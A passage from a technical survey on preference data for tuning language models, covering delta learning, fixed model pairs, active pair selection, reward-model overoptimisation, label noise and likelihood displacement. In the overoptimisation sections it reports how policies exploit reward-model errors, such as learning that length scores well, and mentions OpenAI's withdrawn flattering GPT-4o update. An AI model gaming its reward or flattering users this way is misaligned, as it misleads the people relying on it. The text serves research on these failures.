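A team can also skip labels altogether by always having a large model write the chosen answer and a small model the rejected one.

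### The delta learning hypothesis

That shortcut comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answer would then not help, or would make the model worse, while preference tuning on the pair would teach the model to write better answers than either one.

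The simplest test defined quality as the number of bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Using DPO to train the model to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs gave 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a preference pair gives the model a direction of change without a stopping point.

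A second test compared answers by ordinary quality, using the UltraFeedback data set without answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In a third test, training the same model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its score by 0.4 points, and reversing the preference lowered it by 0.7.

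The gains were larger in a full-scale test against Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for tuning language models. Its preference data pair answers from strong models, some with 72 billion parameters or more, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but used small models to write all the answers, and labelled the larger model's answer in each pair as chosen.

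| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs in the last row, so about a fifth of the labels were wrong by its judgement. Replacing all the labels with GPT-4o's own gave 62.9, so the corrections brought no benefit on average.

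To separate the quality gap between paired answers from their absolute quality, the team tried all 21 pairs of models from the Qwen 2.5 family and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the starting model's own, better ones added little. The two data sets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion ones did harm even though their gap was positive. When training on them, DPO lowered the probability of both answers in a pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that this hurts most when both answers are much better than the policy's, because the policy is then learning to avoid good behaviour.

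They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine α of its angle with the true direction. The student, with cosine α₀, learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher (α_c) to those of a worse one (α_r). Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

where N measures how far the teachers' difference points towards the student's existing errors. If the teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, the first term is 0.072 for a student at 0.8 and 0.02 for a student at 0.95 (own calculation). A strong student therefore gains less and has less protection against N. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so N is usually close to zero. Language models trained on overlapping web text may share errors, however, and the proof offers less reassurance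 there.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, found that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse, which suggested that it had little left to gain by imitation. But when the developers paired the same reasoning with much worse answers and trained the model on the pairs with DPO, results improved on a wide range of benchmarks.

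### What a fixed pair of models also teaches

If the same large model always writes the chosen answer, anything that distinguishes its style from the small model's will predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. Let p_c and p_r be the shares of the two models' answers that have some feature, such as bullet points. Someone who looks only at that feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

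$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the chosen answer with 75% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce that accuracy. With many models, the one that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so much of the effect cancels unless better models use more bullet points. An average over all prompts can also hide the problem, since a model may use more headings than its partner in mathematics and fewer in coding.

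The team trained six small chat models on a data set whose answers came from many models and whose labels came from a judge model. Each model's average score rose. When a fixed pair of models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the answers and no judge was used, three of the six got worse and the others stayed level or gained much less. Other fixed pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families did little better. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the prompts were designed for, the original data raised the average by 4.8 points and the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1. Using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

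This is hard to reconcile with the Tülu result. Geng and colleagues also gained 5 points on OLMo-2-7B-SFT with a fixed pair, slightly more than the original data gave. Their students were mostly larger than those of Curci and colleagues, who did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the fixed pair that had worked best. A fixed pair is easy enough to try, but nobody can yet predict from the models involved whether it will work.

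### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine selection rules on the same answers. Their system handles 64 prompts at a time, in five steps:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks scores each answer. The mean is the estimated score, and the spread among the networks is the uncertainty.
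3. A selection rule picks two answers per prompt.
4. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, decides which is better.
5. The ensemble trains on all the labels so far, and the next batch begins.

The team then trained a new reward model and a new DPO policy on each finished data set. The table shows gains over the starting model, in points out of 100, for about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The DPO column averages scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the policy's answers with another model's, and on tests of mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness. The reward model column shows results on RewardBench 2. The average gap is the mean rating of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected answers, on a 1–5 scale (own calculation).

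| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average gap | DPO policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 0.94 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 3.32 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Fixed pair, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | 1.63 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.51 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 2 | 0.27 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
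| Two likely winners (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | 0.18 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Largest expected gap (DRTS) | 2 | 2.78 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest expected gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 2.59 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | | | +3.7 | +29.5 |

For DPO, the rules that produce wide gaps clearly did best. AlpacaEval 2 inflates their lead because its scores moved much further than those on the other benchmarks. Without it the lead is smaller, but DRTS still gained 8.3 points, the fixed pair 7.7 and DeltaUCB 6.7, compared with 3.6 for random selection (own calculation).

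The rating gap doesn't fully explain the results. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the widest gap but not the best result. Random pairs already had an average gap of 0.96, and wider gaps still helped a great deal, even though Geng and colleagues saw gains level off at 0.55 with the same starting model. The two studies used different judges to rate the answers, so a gap of 0.55 may not mean the same thing in both. It isn't a reliable target until someone repeats the measurement with one judge.

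The results for reward models were different. The most uncertain pairs, almost useless for DPO, did as well as random ones, and the fixed pair did far worse than anything else. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. The formula for fixed pairs suggests that a reward model may get the labels right by recognising which of two models wrote an answer, which doesn't help on RewardBench 2. The fixed pair also lost its advantage with IPO and SimPO, two tuning methods that change DPO's loss. It gained 9.8 points with IPO and 14.5 with SimPO, compared with 12.3 and 16.6 for random pairs. DRTS's lead over random selection fell from 8.1 points with DPO to 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO.

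The two new rules' reward model gains may not be real. When the team repeated its selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged +27.7 and DeltaUCB +28.2 on RewardBench 2, about the same as random selection's +27.8 in the main table. For DPO, the averages were +11.4 and +10.1, still far above random. Tuning may explain the earlier reward model gains. The team tried 12 ensemble settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best evaluation scores, while the random, best-of-four and best-against-worst rules had no such settings to tune.

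### How large is the saving?

The main claim is that the gap rules give comparable or better results with as little as one sixth of the labels. This holds for DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the rules beat 60,000 chosen at random. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs chosen by the rules to match training on the full set, which is a third fewer labels.

This count leaves out the labels used to train the reward model that supplies the ensemble's features. That model belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs. Its features already contained useful information about which answers were better, so a team working in a language or specialism that no existing reward model covers well could save far fewer labels. The method doesn't save computing either. Thirty models had to answer every prompt, which took about 600 GPU hours,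 and for the experiments the judge rated all the answers in advance, which took another 600.

A smaller pool of models can work if it is varied. In a test with DRTS, using all 30 models gave a gain of 11.2 points. The five largest and five smallest together gave 9.0, the 15 smallest gave 7.3, and the 15 largest gave only 1.7. When every answer is good, a gap rule has few large gaps to choose from.

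### When comparisons are really ratings

The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback rates each answer separately, from 1 to 5, for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. For each criterion, the system averages the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so an answer can score 4.37. The system then prefers the answer with the higher average across the four criteria. In the team's tests, this method produced no ties, while asking the judge for a single digit left 14.7% of pairs tied.

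The labels are converted from ratings, so the order of the answers cannot affect them and they never contradict one another. But a difference of 0.01 is enough to decide the winner, and the earlier section showed that ratings and direct comparisons disagree most on close pairs. The rules that choose two likely winners produce average gaps of only 0.18 and 0.27, so direct comparison would probably overturn many of their labels. It would overturn far fewer at a gap of 2.6. Converted ratings may therefore exaggerate the lead of the gap rules, or direct comparisons may be so noisy on close pairs that using them would increase the lead. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

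It also doesn't show what would happen with human annotators. The judge agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of pairs in one check, and its errors are consistent because it gives the same rating every time. People would make more scattered mistakes on close pairs, which strengthens the case for choosing pairs with wide gaps, but they might also value qualities that none of the four ratings covers.

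### Random selection with the policy's own answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is much less favourable to active selection. It uses online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them. The active rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy is least certain, measured by the average improbability of its own answers. From those prompts, it picks the answer pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which DPO computes from the policy and its starting point.

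They tested policies with up to 7 billion parameters in 27 combinations of data, judge and policy, with three random seeds each. The win rate is against the policy's starting point, and the judge that supplied the labels also decided it. To detect damage, they measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These five combinations show the range of results:

| Data, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
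|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random selection had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. That extra time is substantial when an AI judge supplies the labels, but it would matter less if each label took an expert an hour.

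Oh and colleagues see one advantage in active selection, which is that it prevented some collapses. In one collapse, Gemma-2B ended up returning only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70%. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. The spread between seeds suggests that roughly one of the three runs failed in each of these combinations. That makes about six failures in 81 runs with random selection and about three in 81 with active selection (own calculation), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

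### How far do the two studies conflict?

Neither study supports choosing pairs whose outcome is hard to predict for DPO. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the most uncertain pairs gave a DPO policy 1.6 points, while random pairs gave 4.6.

The experiments appear to conflict over pairing answers with the largest expected gap, but they drew their answers from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models of very different ability, while Oh and colleagues used a single policy. The method's failure on the pool of 15 large models suggests that wide gaps are scarce when all the answers are of similar quality. The random baselines also differ, because one pairs answers from models of different strength and the other pairs two answers from the same policy.

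The rules also estimate gaps differently. DRTS and DeltaUCB use an ensemble built on a strong reward model. The second step of the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also selects wide gaps, but measures them with the policy's implicit reward. At the first training step, the policy is identical to its starting point, so this reward is zero for every answer and gives no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, the rule favours pairs on which the policy has already moved furthest from its starting point, whether or not the answers differ in quality.

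So the studies are compatible. A gap rule can help greatly when the pool contains good and bad answers and a reliable model can tell them apart. Nobody has shown that it helps with a policy's own answers, though one calculation leaves room for hope. If the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt varies normally, the best and worst of eight are on average 2.5 times as far apart as two random ones (own calculation). Training DRTS on such a pool would test this directly. (The next section discusses when a policy's own answers are better training data in the first place.)

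### The case for close pairs

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the opposite advice. It argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs, because their winners are still in doubt after the easy pairs are settled. Its goal is a reward model that ranks every pair in a fixed set correctly.

They start from a flaw in rules that reduce uncertainty wherever it is largest. Suppose one pair's gap lies between 1 and 5, and another's between −0.5 and 1. The first range is wider, but its winner is already known. Their rule instead measures how far a range must shrink before it no longer includes zero:

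$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \text{half-width of the range} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the rule sends the second for a label. One worked case has d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. A rule that uses only width needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while this rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the reported experiments on real preference data, the rule also gave better reward model accuracy and best-of-n results than existing methods.

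The result depends on the goal of ranking answers correctly. Ranking two answers whose quality differs by 0.1 points takes hundreds of labels, but a best-of-n system that picks the wrong one loses only those 0.1 points. The theory also assumes that one answer in every pair is better and that repeated labels will eventually show which. If a pair is close because people differ in taste, the rule can use many labels on a question with no single answer. Zhao and Jun leave open how improving the reward model affects the policy tuned with it. Their rule makes most sense when the reward model must distinguish between strong answers that differ only slightly, and annotators can judge those answers reliably.

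### Comparing answers to different prompts

All these rules pair two answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) questions that restriction. It used existing reward models as simulated annotators and trained new reward models on pairs of answers to different prompts. In best-of-n tests, these models chose better answers than models trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the answers to each prompt were too similar to compare clearly.

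Wider gaps in quality explain part of this. Suppose answer quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a prompt, and average quality has a standard deviation of 1 between prompts. Two answers to different prompts are then typically 2.2 times as far apart as two answers to the same prompt (own calculation), so annotators make fewer mistakes. Comparing answers across prompts also puts the scores for different prompts on one scale, which same-prompt labels cannot do.

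The main limit is that people may not have a common scale for comparing answers to different prompts, as a simulated annotator does. It is hard to say whether a decent sonnet is better than a correct but clumsy proof, and an annotator may end up rewarding the easier or more pleasant prompt. The reward model could learn the same bias. Pairs that mix prompts also don't suit standard DPO, because the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels.

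## How do the same data affect the optimised policy?

The preference pairs that train the best reward model do not always train the best policy. Melikidze and colleagues found that data from the fixed pair of models was the best for DPO but the worst for training reward models.

Part of the reason is that a benchmark tests a reward model on answers already collected, while optimisation searches for answers with the highest score. A mistake on a rare kind of answer therefore barely affects benchmark accuracy, but optimisation can find it. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a policy's answers accurately but scores the other 1%, which are bad, far above the rest. Best-of-64 will return one of the bad answers for 47% of prompts, because that is the chance of drawing at least one in 64 samples (own calculation).

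### How far optimisation moves the policy

The KL divergence between a tuned policy and its starting point is the usual measure of how hard a team has optimised. For best-of-n it has a simple form. An answer that outscores a share u of the policy's answers becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n at 64, the top answer becomes 64 times as likely, while an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 12 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

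$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula is exact if the reward model never gives two samples the same score, and an upper bound otherwise.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as this distance grows. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs without error. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised GPT-3 policies against these models, and scored the policies with the gold model.

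The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly that rate falls. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. If better feedback halved β, the peak gain would double, and the policy could reach four times the KL divergence before the gain peaked (own calculation).

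Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a score can stop tracking quality, the simplest of which is noise. If the reward model's score is real quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any rise in the score is real. Further optimisation still improves the answers, but more slowly than the score suggests, so such noise cannot explain the fall in quality.

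They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the model may learn that length is good, and optimisation will produce answers longer than any in the data. For curation, this suggests that scattered errors mostly waste part of the gain, while false patterns and gaps in coverage can reverse it. (The next section discusses a public case, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.)

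A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off in their experiments. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, so the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

DPO also overoptimises, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and distance but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

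### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher one.

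They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a preprint, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. At the 3.2 nats of best-of-64, even a perfect reward model cannot gain more than about 2.5 standard deviations. With few comparisons the limit is lower, and moving the policy further cannot raise it.

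The theory therefore implies that the permitted distance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify sampling between three and ten times as many answers in best-of-n, depending on which of the paper's two bounds is more accurate (own calculation).

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers from one small policy. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels and recorded the best gain for any n up to 8,192. This peak gain closely followed a constant plus a multiple of √ln M. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 89% as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000 (own calculation). A curve in ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model, but both curves imply that each further gain needs several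 times as much data.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of labels alone, because the team enlarged the data by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. The smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the gain must come from greater prompt variety. The team also didn't train a policy. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates ideal reinforcement learning.

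### When does a benchmark score predict the result?

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, predicts how useful a reward model will be. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of it, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. The team had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a single policy on seven sets of tasks. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Six of the seven sets have checkable answers, so this result concerns correctness more than taste. The models also varied widely in quality, so the correlation may be of little help in choosing between two good ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*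 (2024) even found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the first RewardBench and the results of RLHF.

The results of reinforcement learning were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Tuning the same starting policy with DPO on the same preference data raised its average to 60.3. Weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO one. The team reports the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later overoptimisation and may make the reward models look more alike than they are.

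Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. Performance fell most when the reward model and the policy came from different post-trained versions of Llama. It also fell when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than the one used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to train a reward model from their own policy, using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading that model. All 17 runs began from the same policy, so the size of the drop may differ with other starting policies.

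### The spread of rewards

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between their scores. Suppose a policy gives two answers equal probability. One reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9, and another scores them 1.0 and 0. Both rank the better answer first, but the second pushes the policy towards it ten times as strongly.

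*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. It proves that if the variance is low, the policy improves slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. Multiplying every score by ten would also raise the variance, so a fair comparison must first put the reward models' scores on the same scale.

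Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on data sets that differed in the share of prompts with on-policy pairs. The other prompts kept their original answers from UltraFeedback, and they used the true reward to label every pair. Another reward model ranked all answers perfectly, but its scores were compressed into a narrow range.

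| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

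The model with squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. At first, optimising against one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than optimising the true reward directly. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

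These correlations are based on only six reward models, excluding the true reward. The negative correlation is partly a result of the design, because the perfectly accurate model also had the lowest variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more, but it does show convincingly that high accuracy is not enough.

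High variance alone does not guarantee the best policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. The best reward model also differed from one starting policy to another. Variance mainly affects training speed. In longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when the policy was optimised against the trained reward models instead of the true reward.

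### Why teams collect fresh comparisons

The table above is also a controlled test of on-policy data, because only the answers changed while the starting model and the source of the labels stayed the same. Moving from no on-policy pairs to only on-policy pairs raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 7.3 points and lowered it on UltraFeedback answers by 13.2 points. Razin and colleagues found that reward models accurate only on UltraFeedback answers were poor at training the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

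Mixing on-policy pairs with other pairs kept most of both benefits. With 75% on-policy pairs, accuracy on the policy's answers was 0.4 points below the maximum, and accuracy on the other answers was 10.2 points higher than with on-policy pairs alone. A team with a large public data set may therefore do better to add its own policy's answers to it than to build a new one.

On-policy data go out of date because training changes the policy. For Llama 2, Meta's team collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from recent versions of the model. Each improved version produced answers unlike those in earlier batches, and the team warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it is not trained on the new kind of answer.

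Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of such rounds from their reinforcement learning curve. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, the gain rises by βd ln k. At the distance where a single round would peak, the gain is 69% larger with two rounds and 139% larger with four (own calculation). The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the first, which would probably take a full new batch of labels every time. It therefore does not show whether a team with a fixed number of labels should split them into rounds.

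### How DPO reacts to a wrong label

DPO learns from the labels directly, so a mislabelled pair acts on the policy itself. How strongly it acts depends on the policy's current margin m, which is β times the difference between the two log-probability ratios in the DPO loss. If m is positive when the policy favours the better answer, the slope of the loss gives a correctly labelled pair a weight of σ(−m) and a mislabelled pair a weight of σ(m):

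| Margin in favour of the better answer | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55 |

Every margin is 0 at the start of training, so correct and wrong labels influence the policy equally. As the policy learns, the influence of correct labels shrinks while that of wrong labels grows. At a margin of 2, a wrong label has about seven times as much influence as a correct one. If 12% of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, the opposing influences cancel at this margin and it stops growing (own calculations).

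Wrong labels do the most damage late in training and on pairs with an obvious winner. When two responses are close in quality, the policy's margin is likely to be small, so a wrong label gets only slightly more weight than a correct one. A team with time to recheck only some labels should start with those that contradict a clear difference in quality. A Bradley–Terry reward model weights its pairs in the same way, but a team can test the reward model before using it to train a policy.

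### Measured effects of label noise

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports how policies respond to noisy preferences on two tasks. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. The win rate was above 50% even when 45% of the labels were wrong, and fell below 50% only when the labels were completely random. Three types of noise lowered performance by similar amounts at the same rate.

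This shape fits the earlier calculation, in which a flip rate of e leaves a fraction 1 − 2e of the labels' original lean. That fraction is 0.8 at 10%, 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with 33.6% of the labels flipped. The peak gain still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way, although the curve fitted less tightly. They drew the noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which puts most of the errors on close pairs. Flipping a third of the labels regardless of quality would put many errors on easy pairs and should do more harm.

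Neither result covers systematic bias, such as a tendency to favour longer answers.

### Filtering pairs that already have labels

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, try to reduce the effect of noise on DPO by keeping only pairs with a wide margin. Like filtering by agreement, this exaggerates the preferences a model learns, which partly offsets the shrinkage from random errors. Noise is also less likely to reverse the labels on these pairs.

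Their method uses at least two estimates of each pair's margin. One comes from an ordinary reward model. For the other, the team tunes a small language model with DPO on a random part of the data and reads off its implicit reward. Each margin becomes a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is correct, and the method combines them as

$$P = \frac{P_1P_2}{P_1P_2 + (1-P_1)(1-P_2)}$$

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 combine to give 0.90, while 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.31, so one low probability is enough to push a pair far down the list (own calculations). The team then trains on the pairs at the top.

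Deng and colleagues found that training on the best 10% of UltraFeedback, roughly 6,000 pairs, raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3 to 8 points compared with training on the whole set, across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Melikidze and colleagues similarly found that training on wide-gap pairs beat training on a much larger random set. However, they chose pairs before labelling them, while Deng and colleagues filter a set that is already labelled. Their filter saves training time and may improve the policy, but it does not reduce the cost of annotation.

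Filtering also helped when the policy generated new answers in each round and a reward model selected the best and worst to form pairs. Using 25% of these pairs improved results by about 3%, and the final policy had a win rate of 48.5% on AlpacaEval 2, or 55.0% after a correction for length. Pairs with clearly different scores from one reward model often had nearly equal scores from another that performed similarly on a benchmark. On-policy data can therefore still contain many pairs of little use.

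The two margin estimates in this method were only weakly related on UltraFeedback, and some pairs with a strongly positive implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. Deng and colleagues take this as a reason to combine them, since each may catch errors the other misses. The weak relationship could also mean that one estimate is mostly noise on this data. The main gains are on AlpacaEval 2, and a filter built on a reward model may favour the same features as that benchmark's judge model.

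### When the chosen answer becomes less likely too

Even when a pair is labelled correctly, DPO can lower the probability of both answers, because it only increases the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answer falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 10 and the loss improves. The 19 percentage points they lose go to answers that nobody labelled.

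Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability goes to answers that mean the same as the chosen one. To see where the probability goes, they trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

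The cause is how a language model represents words. Each word has an output vector, and a word becomes more likely when the model's internal state points more in that vector's direction. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including their common meaning.

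A two-number example shows how a word with the opposite meaning can then gain probability. The first number stands for agreement and the second for how ordinary the word is, with "Yes" at (1, 1), "No" at (−1, 1) and "Never" at (−1.5, 0). The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0.5, 1). Adding this difference to the internal state raises the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Yes" by 1.5, so "Yes" can take probability from "No" (own calculation).

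Longer answers can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This is a particular risk with on-policy data, where the model writes both answers in each pair. If the model already refuses most unsafe requests, many pairs will contain two similar refusals, and lowering the probability of both can make harmful answers more likely.

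To find the pairs responsible, they developed the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let S_c be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and S_r the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = S_c \cdot S_r - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

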